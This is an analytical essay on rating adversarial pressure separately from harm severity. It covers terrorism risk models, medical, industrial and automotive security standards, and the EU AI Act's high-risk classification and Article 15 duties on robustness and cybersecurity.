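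Specialists leaned towards keeping the probabilities. In a poll of seven risk and decision analysts, described in a letter that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees were useful for analysing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. Ezell was one of the two researchers who conducted the poll. The analysts were commenting on the approach in general, since some of them didn't know the 2006 assessment.

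### Two targets and two plans

An example shows why it matters when an analyst treats attack probabilities as fixed. A company has two systems, A and B. A successful attack costs it €100,000 on A and €60,000 on B. Half of the attacks on each system now succeed, and 80% of past attacks were on A. The company can afford only one of two plans. Plan 1 cuts the success rate on A to 10% and leaves B unchanged. Plan 2 cuts the rate to 25% on A and 40% on B.

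If attackers keep choosing A 80% of the time, the expected loss per attack is

Plan 1: 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 14

Plan 2: 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 60 = 24.8.

Plan 1 looks much better. But under Plan 1 an attack on A now does an expected 10 of damage, while an attack on B still does 30. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will switch to B.

| | Expected loss if the attack is on A | Expected loss if the attack is on B | 80% of attacks on A | Attacker picks the costlier target |
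|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No new defence** | 50 | 30 | 46 | 50 |
| **Plan 1** | 10 | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| **Plan 2** | 25 | 24 | 24.8 | 25 |

Against this attacker, Plan 2 is better, because it leaves no target much weaker than the other.

The reversal assumes that the two plans cost the same, that an attack happens whichever one the company chooses, and that the attacker knows how well the company has defended each system and can switch between them freely. It also assumes that the attacker values each target by what the company loses, which is often untrue. In the spam filtering game, the spammer's reward and the recipient's loss were separate quantities. Suppose a successful attack brings this attacker 100 on system A but only 10 on system B, perhaps because A holds data that is easy to sell. The attacker will then stay with A under either plan. The company would lose 10 under Plan 1 and 25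 under Plan 2, so Plan 1 is better after all.

The comparison also assumes that all attacks move to B. If a share *q* of attacks still go to A, the expected loss is 30 − 20*q* under Plan 1 and 24 + *q* under Plan 2. Plan 2 is therefore better only if *q* is below about 0.29, which means B's share of attacks must rise from 20% to more than 71%. Card fraud shows that displacement happens, but the British figures don't show that it is usually so complete. The company's records also suggest that its attackers don't all choose the most damaging target, because 20% of them chose B before either plan, when an attack on A did more expected damage.

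### Planning for the attacker's response

Cox recommends replacing the fixed probabilities with a two-level calculation. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible plan, then chooses the plan that does best against that response:

minimise over plans *d* the loss *L*(*d*, *a*\*(*d*)),

where *a*\*(*d*) is the attack that the attacker would most want to make under plan *d*. The last column of the table is this calculation for two plans. The National Research Council recommended that DHS draw on the military's experience with models of this kind, and noted more than 100 student studies of power, water, transport and other networks at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked. That is good evidence that people can carry out the calculation on realistic networks. It doesn't test whether attackers behave as the models assume.

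DHS thought they often would not. It objected that the committee's proposed models relied on terrorists knowing which choices would do the most damage. The government's own models couldn't always predict that for a biological attack, and terrorists were unlikely to have better ones. A realistic model would have to include the damage terrorists expect to cause, and DHS had no data on that. This objection has force because a company that prepares for an all-knowing attacker may neglect the clumsier attacks that cause most of its losses.

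Brown and Cox suggest a way to plan without knowing exactly what the attacker knows. The defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with the available evidence, then picks the plan whose worst result over that range is the least bad. In the two-system example, suppose the company believes that between 0% and 80% of attacks will go to A. It could lose up to 30 under Plan 1 and up to 24.8 under Plan 2, so it should choose Plan 2. If the company could rule out anything below 50%, the worst result under Plan 1 would fall to 20, and Plan 1 would be the better choice. Better information about how readily attackers switch targets can therefore change the decision on its own.

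A compromise called adversarial risk analysis assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals and beliefs and derives the likely attacks from them. Rios and Rios Insua explore its use against terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume common knowledge between the two sides.

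Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that its attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and a 30% chance that the attacker is the data seller. Under Plan 1, the first would attack B and the second would attack A, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24. Under Plan 2, both would attack A, for a loss of 25. Plan 1 is now better, and Plan 2 would be better only if the chance of the first kind of attacker exceeded 75%. The company still uses probabilities, but it now calculates the chance of an attack on B, which is 70% under Plan 1 and zero under Plan 2.

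The two sides' positions are fairly close. Ezell and colleagues count decision trees as probabilistic analysis and discuss game theory as a possible tool. Brown and Cox say that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. Another group of critics, whose work is described in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, would keep probabilistic analysis for judging attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the possible damage. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether an expert should estimate the probability of each attack directly or a model should derive it from the attacker's aims and options.

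### A better estimate or a separate scale

The worked example partly supports the double-counting objection. The ordinary formula gives the right answer if the company recalculates the attack probabilities for each plan. If the attacker wants the most damage, the probability of an attack under Plan 1 is zero for A and one for B, and the formula gives 0 × 0.1 × 100 + 1 × 0.5 × 60 = 30. The mistake was to keep using 80%. Likelihood can account for attackers, but only if the analyst models how they respond to the defence. That takes a better likelihood estimate, but the arithmetic doesn't require a separate scale.

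A regulator therefore also shouldn't add points for adversarial pressure to an expected loss that already includes attacks. Recording pressure next to harm severity doesn't count attacks twice, because severity leaves out likelihood. In the example at the start of this section, severity is the €1,000 that each failure costs, and the 18 attacks are counted only as adversarial pressure.

A separate pressure rating is useful in practice because the total expected damage doesn't show how much of it comes from attacks. A system with 20 accidental failures a year has the same expected damage, €20,000, as the one with two accidents and 18 attacks. If each maker halved its accidents, the first system's losses would fall to €10,000 and the second's only to €19,000. To predict how a new defence would affect the second system's losses, its maker would need to know what the attackers want, how skilled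 they are and how easily they can try something else. A pressure rating would have to summarise these facts, and a good likelihood model also needs them as inputs.

The model is the better tool for a company choosing between two defences. But a legislator has to sort whole categories of systems, many of which don't exist yet, and can't calculate how attackers would respond to each maker's defences. A rough rating could still identify the systems whose makers should do that calculation. It would have some of the problems that Brown and Cox found in expert estimates. So would the exploitability ratings used in product security, which grade how easily someone could attack a weakness.

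Those weaknesses matter less where attacks are common. An email provider can count the attacks on its spam filter every day, whereas DHS had to ask experts about attacks that had mostly never happened. But spammers can react within days, so the provider would have to keep updating its count.

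## Medical, industrial and automotive standards that rate attackers separately

Engineers were grading accidents in chemical plants, medical devices and cars long before anyone could attack these systems over a network. Once the systems went online, regulators and standards bodies in all three fields added a second assessment to cover attackers, although what it measures varies by field.

### Two assessments for one medical device

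The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its non-binding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026) recommends that manufacturers assess security risk separately from safety risk.

One reason to assess security separately from safety is that the possible harms may differ. A safety assessment covers injury, damage to property or the environment, and care that patients miss because a device is unavailable. A security assessment may also cover less direct routes to harm. In 2020, for example, a ransomware attack on a German hospital forced it to divert patients.

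The other reason is that safety engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but the FDA holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling. The critics in the terrorism debate similarly thought that fixed attack probabilities were misleading. The FDA instead asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, meaning how easily and by what technical means someone could exploit a weakness.

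Suppose an infusion pump has a valve that sticks once in a million hours and a service password that is the same on every pump and appears in the manual. Either fault could cause an overdose. A failure rate describes the valve well, but it is no use for the password, which may have caused no overdoses in ten years and could cause hundreds next week if an attacker uses it.

Exploitability also changes with time. If a penetration tester (someone hired to attack the device) breaks in before the device goes on sale, the FDA expects real attackers to find it easier to do the same as the device ages. It therefore says manufacturers should either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. They should also assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, block and replay messages.

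The FDA bases the amount of cybersecurity paperwork on a device's security risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little, but the same thermometer needs much more if it is connected to a network or if a safety-critical machine relies on its readings. The FDA tells manufacturers not to use its separate scale for software documentation to decide this amount, because a device with a high software risk may have a low cybersecurity risk, and vice versa. This supports the claim that severity doesn't predict exposure to attack, although the FDA doesn't report how often the two diverge.

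Since March 2023, American law has required makers of medical "cyber devices" to submit security information, including a list of the device's software components. A device qualifies if it contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The definition doesn't include how badly the device could hurt someone, so both a connected thermometer and a connected pacemaker can qualify.

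But exploitability measures how easy an attack would be, while adversarial pressure depends on how many people are trying. A pump with a published password is very exploitable even if nobody wants to attack it. The American rules are therefore good evidence for assessing accidents and attacks separately, but weaker evidence for rating how hard attackers try.

### Failure rates and attackers in industrial plants

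A boiler may have an automatic function that cuts off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, a general standard for such functions first published in 1998, gives each one a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a level 2 function that fails once in every 200 times it is needed. If the boiler's pressure gets too high once a year, such a function will fail to prevent a dangerous event about once in 200 years.

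An intruder can make this calculation wrong. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes how someone who breaks into a control system could create a hazard, make it more frequent or disable the function that guards against it. If an intruder raised the pressure every day and the function still failed once in 200 demands, it would fail nearly twice a year. An intruder who disabled the function first would need to raise the pressure only once.

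IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they list hazards. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a separate security analysis, for which the standard refers them to the IEC 62443 series. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that this is too weak, since IEC 61508 doesn't require any specific security measure.

IEC 62443 also has four levels, but it defines them by the attacker a system should withstand. The table lists Lundteigen's failure rates for functions needed less than once a year beside descriptions of these attackers. The descriptions come from *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview by ISAGCA, an industry alliance that supports IEC 62443.

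| Level | Safety integrity level: dangerous failures allowed | Security level: attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | Casual or accidental violation |
| **2** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation |
| **3** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems, moderate motivation |
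| **4** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial systems, high motivation |

Safety integrity levels and security levels have only their numbering in common. A safety integrity level is a band of probabilities, while a security level is a set of qualitative requirements (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2016). An engineer can't convert one into the other, and a safety function with a very low failure rate may have hardly any protection against an intruder.

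Safety and security work also follow different timetables. *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik, 2019) calls machine safety "rather a static field" and security a "moving target". A manufacturer does most of the safety work once, before the machine's first use, while security work continues for as long as the machine runs and also involves the companies that install, service and operate it.

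### Target, capability and achieved levels

IEC 62443 uses its levels in three ways. The target level is the protection the plant's owner wants for a zone, which is a group of equipment with similar security needs. The capability level is the protection a product can provide when properly configured. The achieved level is the protection the installed system actually has.

Suppose an owner sets a target of 3 for the zone that contains the boiler controls and buys a controller with a capability of 3. If the installer leaves the factory password in place, the achieved level may be only 1. A regulator who checked only the target and the product would miss the problem. If the owner has to keep an old controller with a capability of 1, a well-configured firewall or another safeguard may make up the difference.

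Each level can also be a list of seven numbers, one for each type of requirement, such as checking users' identities, keeping data confidential or keeping the system available. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). The first 1 is for confidentiality, which matters little if an eavesdropper could learn only the boiler's temperature. Separate numbers show a weakness in one area that an average could hide.

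The attacker descriptions are less flexible. Means, resources, skill and motivation rise more or less together from level 2 to level 4, but real attackers often combine them differently. Many spammers have simple tools and generic skills but a great deal of motivation, so they don't fit level 2, which describes less motivated attackers, or level 4, which describes better-equipped ones.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) rates a hostile source separately for capability, intent and targeting. A dismissed employee with a grudge might rate low on capability but high on intent and targeting. A spammer who writes to everyone might rate high on intent but low on targeting. For accidental sources, such as a power cut or a clerk's mistake, the guide rates the range of effects instead, because accidents have no intent or chosen target. Of the schemes compared here, this one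 comes closest to rating adversarial pressure directly.

### A headlamp under ISO/SAE 21434

Car makers rate each possible attack on two four-level scales under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Impact is how much harm the attack would do to road users' safety, finances, privacy or use of the vehicle. Attack feasibility is how easy the attack would be to carry out. Analysts combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

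*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard's headlamp example. An attacker gets into the car's navigation unit over Bluetooth, moves through the internal network and sends a false signal that switches off the headlamps. The driver, travelling at medium speed at night, hits a tree.

Analysts can rate feasibility by adding up points for five factors. This method is adapted from the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying secure products. More points mean a harder attack. Feasibility is high at 13 points or fewer, medium at 14 to 19, low at 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. The points below follow the standard's example scale, but the judgements about the headlamp are invented for illustration.

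| | First attacker | After someone publishes the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Time needed** | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| **Expertise** | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| **Knowledge of the system** | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| **Opportunity** | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| **Equipment** | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | 18 (medium) | 9 (high) |

The standard's example matrix, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce, turns the two ratings into a risk value.

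| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Medium** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Low** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Very low** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the analysts rate the collision as severe, the risk value is 4 at first and rises to 5 once the method is public, because the attack has become easier even though the crash is no worse. An attacker could also use Bluetooth to block the information about approaching cars, which would leave the lights stuck on low beam. If this second attack were as feasible as the first was before publication but had only a moderate impact, its risk value would be 2.

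A severe attack that is hard to carry out and a moderate one that is easy both get a combined rating of 3, though the first might call for a mechanical backup and the second for a software update. The combined rating doesn't show this difference, but analysts can still see it if they keep the original ratings for severity and ease of attack. According to Unger and colleagues, the decision about how to treat a risk rests mainly on those two ratings.

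The matrix also gives every attack with a negligible impact a rating of 1, however easy the attack is. That is sensible for deciding which faults could hurt a driver. But if makers of spam filters used the same matrix and counted one missed advertisement as a negligible impact, the rating would be 1 whether spammers attacked the filter once a year or a million times a day.

Feasibility is also difficult to rate consistently. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines the three example methods in the standard. Two of them give a very low rating to every attack that requires physical access to the car, so attacks on an open service port and a well-protected chip get the same rating. The third, which assigns points, can rate them differently, but the result depends heavily on which attacker the analyst assumes, since a car's owner has unlimited time with it and a thief may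 have only minutes.

One example uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's computer skip a security check. The points method gave this attack all four possible ratings, depending on the assumed attacker and on whether anyone had already published the technique. With a major impact, its risk value ranged from 1 to 4. Some of that variation is useful, because publication makes an attack easier. The rest comes from the choice of assumed attacker, so two competent analysts could disagree about the same component, and a manufacturer could choose whichever attacker gave the more convenient answer.

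A planned companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, would let car makers set a target for attack feasibility. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes this "targeted attack feasibility" as the rating designers expect once their defences are in place, much like a target level in IEC 62443. The draft also has assurance levels, which set how thorough and independent the security work must be. It was still a draft in July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026).

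### The case for consequences alone

In November 2025, Caudle, who sells a competing method, argued that security levels should depend only on consequences, not on the attacker. His example is a boiler, which explodes the same way no matter who sent the command. A plant's owner can work out what an explosion would destroy, but can't predict who will attack.

Some companies already rate cyberattacks by the harm they could cause. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes a scale on which level 1 is a mild inconvenience such as a nuisance alarm, level 2 slows production, level 3 halts it or damages equipment, and level 4 could kill someone or destroy major equipment. It argues that levels based on attackers' skills make it hard to compare a cyberattack with the other risks a company might spend money on. If both are on the same scale, a board can weigh an explosion caused by a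 hacker against one caused by corrosion.

Caudle's commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but much of it is sound for dangerous plants. Industrial control equipment lasts about 10 to 20 years, according to Kosmowski and colleagues, and nobody can predict who will want to attack a boiler in 2040. Attackers also hit systems they may never have thought about. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 affected hospitals, medical devices and car companies worldwide, and a forecast of who might target a particular infusion pump would probably have missed it.

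An attacker rating can also be used to justify too little protection. Under the automotive matrix, an attack with a severe impact gets a risk rating of only 2 if its feasibility is very low, and Breier and Hou found that two of the example methods rate the feasibility of every physical attack as very low. An owner who wanted to save money could similarly give a boiler a low rating by deciding that nobody would bother to attack it. If an explosion could kill people, it is safer to require a minimum level of protection, however unlikely an attack seems.

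However, owners can still consider consequences under IEC 62443. A target level of 3 means that the defences should withstand a specified kind of attacker, not that such an attacker is expected. The owner chooses the target through a risk assessment, and the contents list of IEC 62443-3-2 (IEC, 2020) has separate steps for threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and likelihood. Cusimano and Morella (2019) describe their assessment method as "consequence-driven" and aligned with that document, whose development Cusimano chaired. An owner can therefore put consequences first and still use the attacker descriptions.

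Those descriptions are useful because the size of the explosion doesn't determine what kind of protection the boiler needs. An owner who knew only that the boiler could kill people might install a second pressure sensor of the same type. That would help if the first sensor broke, but not if an intruder could send false readings from both. A mechanical relief valve would help in either case, which is a good argument for studying the explosion before the attacker. ISA recommends that the most serious scenarios lead either to safeguards that a cyberattack can't defeat or to an appropriate security level. When a plant has to rely on software, its engineers need to know what sort of attacker to test the software against.

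The objection is much weaker for systems that do little harm each time they fail. On PERA's scale, a spam filter would probably always stay at level 1, because a missed advertisement is a mild inconvenience. Caudle could fairly answer that mild inconveniences don't justify heavy legal duties. But a filter that its maker tested once and never updated could fail like the one in the 2004 experiment, which missed every spam message after the simulated spammer added a few words.

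Small harms can also add up. Most remote purchase frauds in Britain are small, but criminals commit millions of them a year. A consequence scale that counted the total loss instead of each single loss would rank payment fraud much higher. To estimate next year's total, though, someone would still have to assess the attackers by judging how many frauds they will attempt and how many will succeed.

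The severity of harm is also a poor guide to when a defence needs renewing. A boiler explosion will be about as destructive in ten years as it is now, so a level based on severity alone will stay the same. But someone may publish a way into the boiler's controller, as in the headlamp example, and suddenly make an attack far easier. A regulator could require frequent retests for every system whose failure would have grave consequences, and for a few hundred dangerous plants that might be simpler than rating attackers. That rule still wouldn't cover the spam filter, which needs frequent updates although its failures are minor.

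### Whether separate ratings improve outcomes

Neither these standards nor the studies of them show fewer injuries or successful attacks where companies use separate ratings, which would be the strongest evidence for using them. The FDA writes only that its principles "are expected to have a positive impact" on safety and effectiveness. Breier and Hou tested whether feasibility ratings are consistent and found serious problems, but they didn't test whether cars became safer.

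Unger and colleagues come closer to showing that the approach is practical. In a project for a German federal railway research centre, they rated impact and attack feasibility for 21 possible uses of future technology, then added countermeasures until each risk reached the lowest level. Their diagrams had more than 900 elements in total, so the method can cope with large systems. But they measured success by the ratings themselves, so if the analysts misjudged how easy an attack was, the final rating would be wrong too.

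The American law on connected medical devices offers one possible test of separate assessment. Researchers could compare devices that manufacturers submitted shortly before and shortly after 29 March 2023, when the requirement took effect, by counting the serious vulnerabilities found in each group over the same number of years. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to separate assessment, because the law also required manufacturers to list their software components and plan for new vulnerabilities. Attackers and security researchers may also have examined one group more closely than the other, so a fair comparison would need some measure of adversarial pressure.

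## The EU AI Act and its list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for accidents and attacks, much like the standards for medical devices and industrial plants. But they bind only the providers of high-risk systems, and how hard people try to defeat a system plays almost no part in deciding whether it is high-risk. (A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.)

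### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which providers may sell if they meet a list of requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as image generators, whose output providers must mark as artificial. Everything else is minimal-risk and largely unregulated by the Act.

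Resistance to attack does matter for one of the bans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems meant to produce such material and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. According to the law's preamble, the safeguards have to account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Whether an image generator is legal could therefore depend partly on how well it resists such attempts by its users.

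Providers don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, so nobody can yet measure how the requirements affect real systems. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of uses and on 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

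Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get further relief. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), their providers have to comply only after a significant change to the design, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could work badly for systems under attack, because a provider who redesigns a system to keep up with attackers may lose the exemption. How often that happens will depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

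### Regulated products and the eight areas of Annex III

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. AI that reads mammograms, for example, will usually qualify as a medical device. The Omnibus tied the definition of a safety component to the provider's stated purpose, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient doesn't count.

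The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is on the list. For this route, the European Commission calls the system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Misuse is by definition outside that purpose, so neither misuse nor an outsider's efforts to fool the system can make it high-risk, however often the provider expects them.

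The Commission expects some providers to try to avoid the high-risk classification. If a company advertises a system as suitable for almost anything, excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service won't be enough to keep the system off the list. A company also can't avoid it by splitting a recruitment tool into modules that each look harmless, because the draft treats the combination as a single system. Adding a person to check the output doesn't change the system's intended purpose either.

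Article 6(3) of the Act lets some listed systems off. The Commission calls it a filter, and it applies to a system meant only for one of these jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- spotting departures from past patterns of decisions, with proper human review
- preparing for an assessment

The filter can exempt a tool that sorts school applications by the year group applied for, but not one that ranks the applicants or any system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's behaviour or finances. Providers decide for themselves whether a condition applies, and nobody separately assesses how much harm the system could do. Severity therefore affects classification mainly through the list, which legislators drew up in advance.

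The conditions mostly concern how much a system influences a decision about a person, and none concerns how easily someone could manipulate the system. For example, a tool that detects duplicate documents can qualify even if applicants have good reason to disguise their duplicates.

All this comes from draft guidelines, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by late November, when the Commission was still collecting comments on other documents for high-risk systems. One was a template for assessing how these systems affect fundamental rights, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

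### From a spam filter to a benefit fraud detector

Four systems show what the list responds to. The entries about opponents and about the cost of a mistake are rough judgements.

| | Treatment under the Act | Likely opponents | Possible cost to someone wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email spam filter** | Minimal risk | Spammers | A lost message |
| **Credit scoring** | High-risk | Applicants who game the score, some fraudsters | A refused loan or tenancy |
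| **Financial fraud detection** | Excepted from the credit entry | People with forged documents or stolen identities | A blocked payment, sometimes a refused loan |
| **Benefit fraud flagging** | High-risk | People with forged documents or stolen identities | A delayed or refused benefit |

The spam filter is minimal-risk because it matches no use in Annex III. Spammers have spent two decades trying to defeat such filters, but that doesn't affect the classification.

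AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score is high-risk. The European Commission explains that the result often decides whether someone can get a loan, housing, electricity or a telephone service, and that the system may discriminate. The limits of the entry also reflect the severity of harm. It excludes systems that assess only companies and those meant solely for premium credit cards or holiday loans, which people can more easily do without.

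The credit entry exempts AI whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as a tool that looks for forged identity cards or altered bank statements in loan applications. A model that scores card payments, like the one Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, would fall outside the entry even without this exception, because it doesn't assess anyone's ability to repay a loan.

A public authority's tool that looks for signs of fraud in sickness benefit applications is high-risk, even if it only flags applications and an official decides whether each one is fraudulent. According to the draft guidelines, a flag can still lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

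The bank's document checker and the authority's flagging tool face similar attackers. Someone could use the same forged payslip to apply for a loan and for housing benefit, and could improve the forgery if either attempt failed. One tool may well attract more skilled attackers than the other, but that isn't why the Act treats the tools differently.

The classification depends on how the tools affect the person being assessed. The Commission notes that people who claim benefits typically rely on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority. They also can't take their claim elsewhere, whereas a bank customer whose card payment looks suspicious can often clear it up with a phone call.

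That is a sensible reason for stricter rules on the benefits tool, but it doesn't fit every case. The exception for fraud detection still applies when the bank uses the tool's output in its credit assessment. If the tool mistook an honest applicant's bank statement for a forgery, the applicant could lose a mortgage without any of the Act's high-risk safeguards, even though those safeguards would apply if a scoring system refused the same person because of a mistake about their income.

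The list also leaves out some systems that well-equipped opponents attack. A tool that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement falls outside the benefits entry, although a company that invents invoices may be harder to catch than a person who exaggerates an illness. An accounting firm's money-laundering detector isn't high-risk under the law enforcement entries, because the firm runs it on its own behalf and not for the police.

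### Errors and attacks in Article 15

Once a system is classified as high-risk, the Act does distinguish accidents from attacks. Article 15 requires the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analyse how the article separates accidents from attacks in its fourth and fifth paragraphs.

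| | Article 15(4): robustness | Article 15(5): cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause of failure** | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses |
| **Standard** | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with measures that suit the circumstances and risks |
| **Examples of what to address** | Failed components, feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Poisoned training data, evasion, theft of confidential information |

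A new X-ray machine that changes the look of the images falls under paragraph 4, while an image that someone has altered to mislead the system falls under paragraph 5. The Commission first made this division in its 2021 proposal for the Act. Ethics guidelines from 2019, on which the Act builds, and a Commission white paper from 2020 had both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness.

The Act therefore supports the claim that accidents and attacks call for different duties. But as Nolte and colleagues point out, only high-risk systems have to meet Article 15. The article will require protection against deliberate manipulation for the authority's benefits tool but not for the bank's document checker, even if the same forger targets both. Paragraph 5 applies to the benefits tool because the tool could harm claimants, most of whom are honest.

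The wording also suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks than for accidents, since "resilient" is a weaker requirement than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues think this may be because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do. They add that no provider can foresee every attack. A lower standard is fair to providers, but it's odd for systems under constant attack, where deliberate manipulation may cause most failures.

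Adversarial pressure could still count when a provider decides how much protection is enough. Paragraph 5 requires measures appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and Nolte and colleagues interpret the circumstances as anything known or foreseeable that may affect cybersecurity, which would surely include frequent attacks. The risks, however, are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a fraudster tricks the benefits tool into passing a false claim, the direct loss falls on the public budget. A provider might conclude that it needs only modest protection against this kind of attack, but much more against one that gets honest claimants flagged.

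Some hostile claimants may also not be attackers in the sense of paragraph 5. A claimant is allowed to submit an application, so "unauthorised third party" is an awkward description, and a lie about income needn't exploit any flaw in the software. Credit applicants who game a score, in Hardt and colleagues' sense of the word, fit even less well because they break no rules. Their behaviour isn't a fault or an error either, though a court might place it under paragraph 4, which mentions problems that arise from a system's interaction with people.

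Providers will also need a way to measure resilience, and the Act lets them choose the accuracy metric. Engineers often measure robustness as the difference between a system's accuracy on ordinary and altered data. Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under some metrics than others, and for rare events the difference can be very large.

Suppose an authority receives 100,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its tool flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 998 honest ones, so it classifies 98,982 claims correctly, an accuracy of 98.98%. Fraudsters then learn to evade the tool, and it flags none of their claims while treating honest ones as before. Its accuracy falls by 0.18 percentage points, to 98.80%, although the share of fraud it catches falls from 90% to zero.

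The duty to perform consistently is just as hard to define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. One tool might catch 80% of fraud every month, while another catches 95% for three months and 35% in the fourth, when claimants discover a new trick. Both average 80%, but only the first would be consistent. This measure would suit systems under attack because it would show the bad months that an average hides. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to settle such questions, but only the one on quality management has appeared.

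Providers can meet the cybersecurity requirement with a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, to the extent that the certificate covers it. That law's definition of a cyber threat includes accidents as well as attacks. A certificate could therefore blur Article 15's distinction between the two, depending on what the certifier tested.

### How a new use could join the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and it must review the list every year. Under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as uses already on the list. To judge that risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page.

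None of the eleven criteria mentions attackers. They cover how widely the system is used, how sensitive its data is, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Several concern those people's position, such as whether they are vulnerable, whether they can opt out and whether the outcome can be reversed. The criteria help distinguish a benefits tool from a card payment check, but they are poor at identifying which of two systems will need a new defence next month.

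Attacks could still count indirectly. One criterion covers harm that a system has already caused and serious concerns that it is likely to cause more, whatever the reason. The Act's general definition of risk also includes the probability of harm, which attackers can raise. Article 7 lets the Commission take attackers into account but does not require it to.

The condition about areas is more restrictive. An ordinary spam filter belongs to none of the eight areas, so the Commission couldn't add it to the list however heavily spammers attacked it. A bank's fraud model is more likely to fall within one, since the draft guidelines count payment services among essential private services. Even then, the Commission would have to show a risk to people's health, safety or rights comparable to that of credit scoring.

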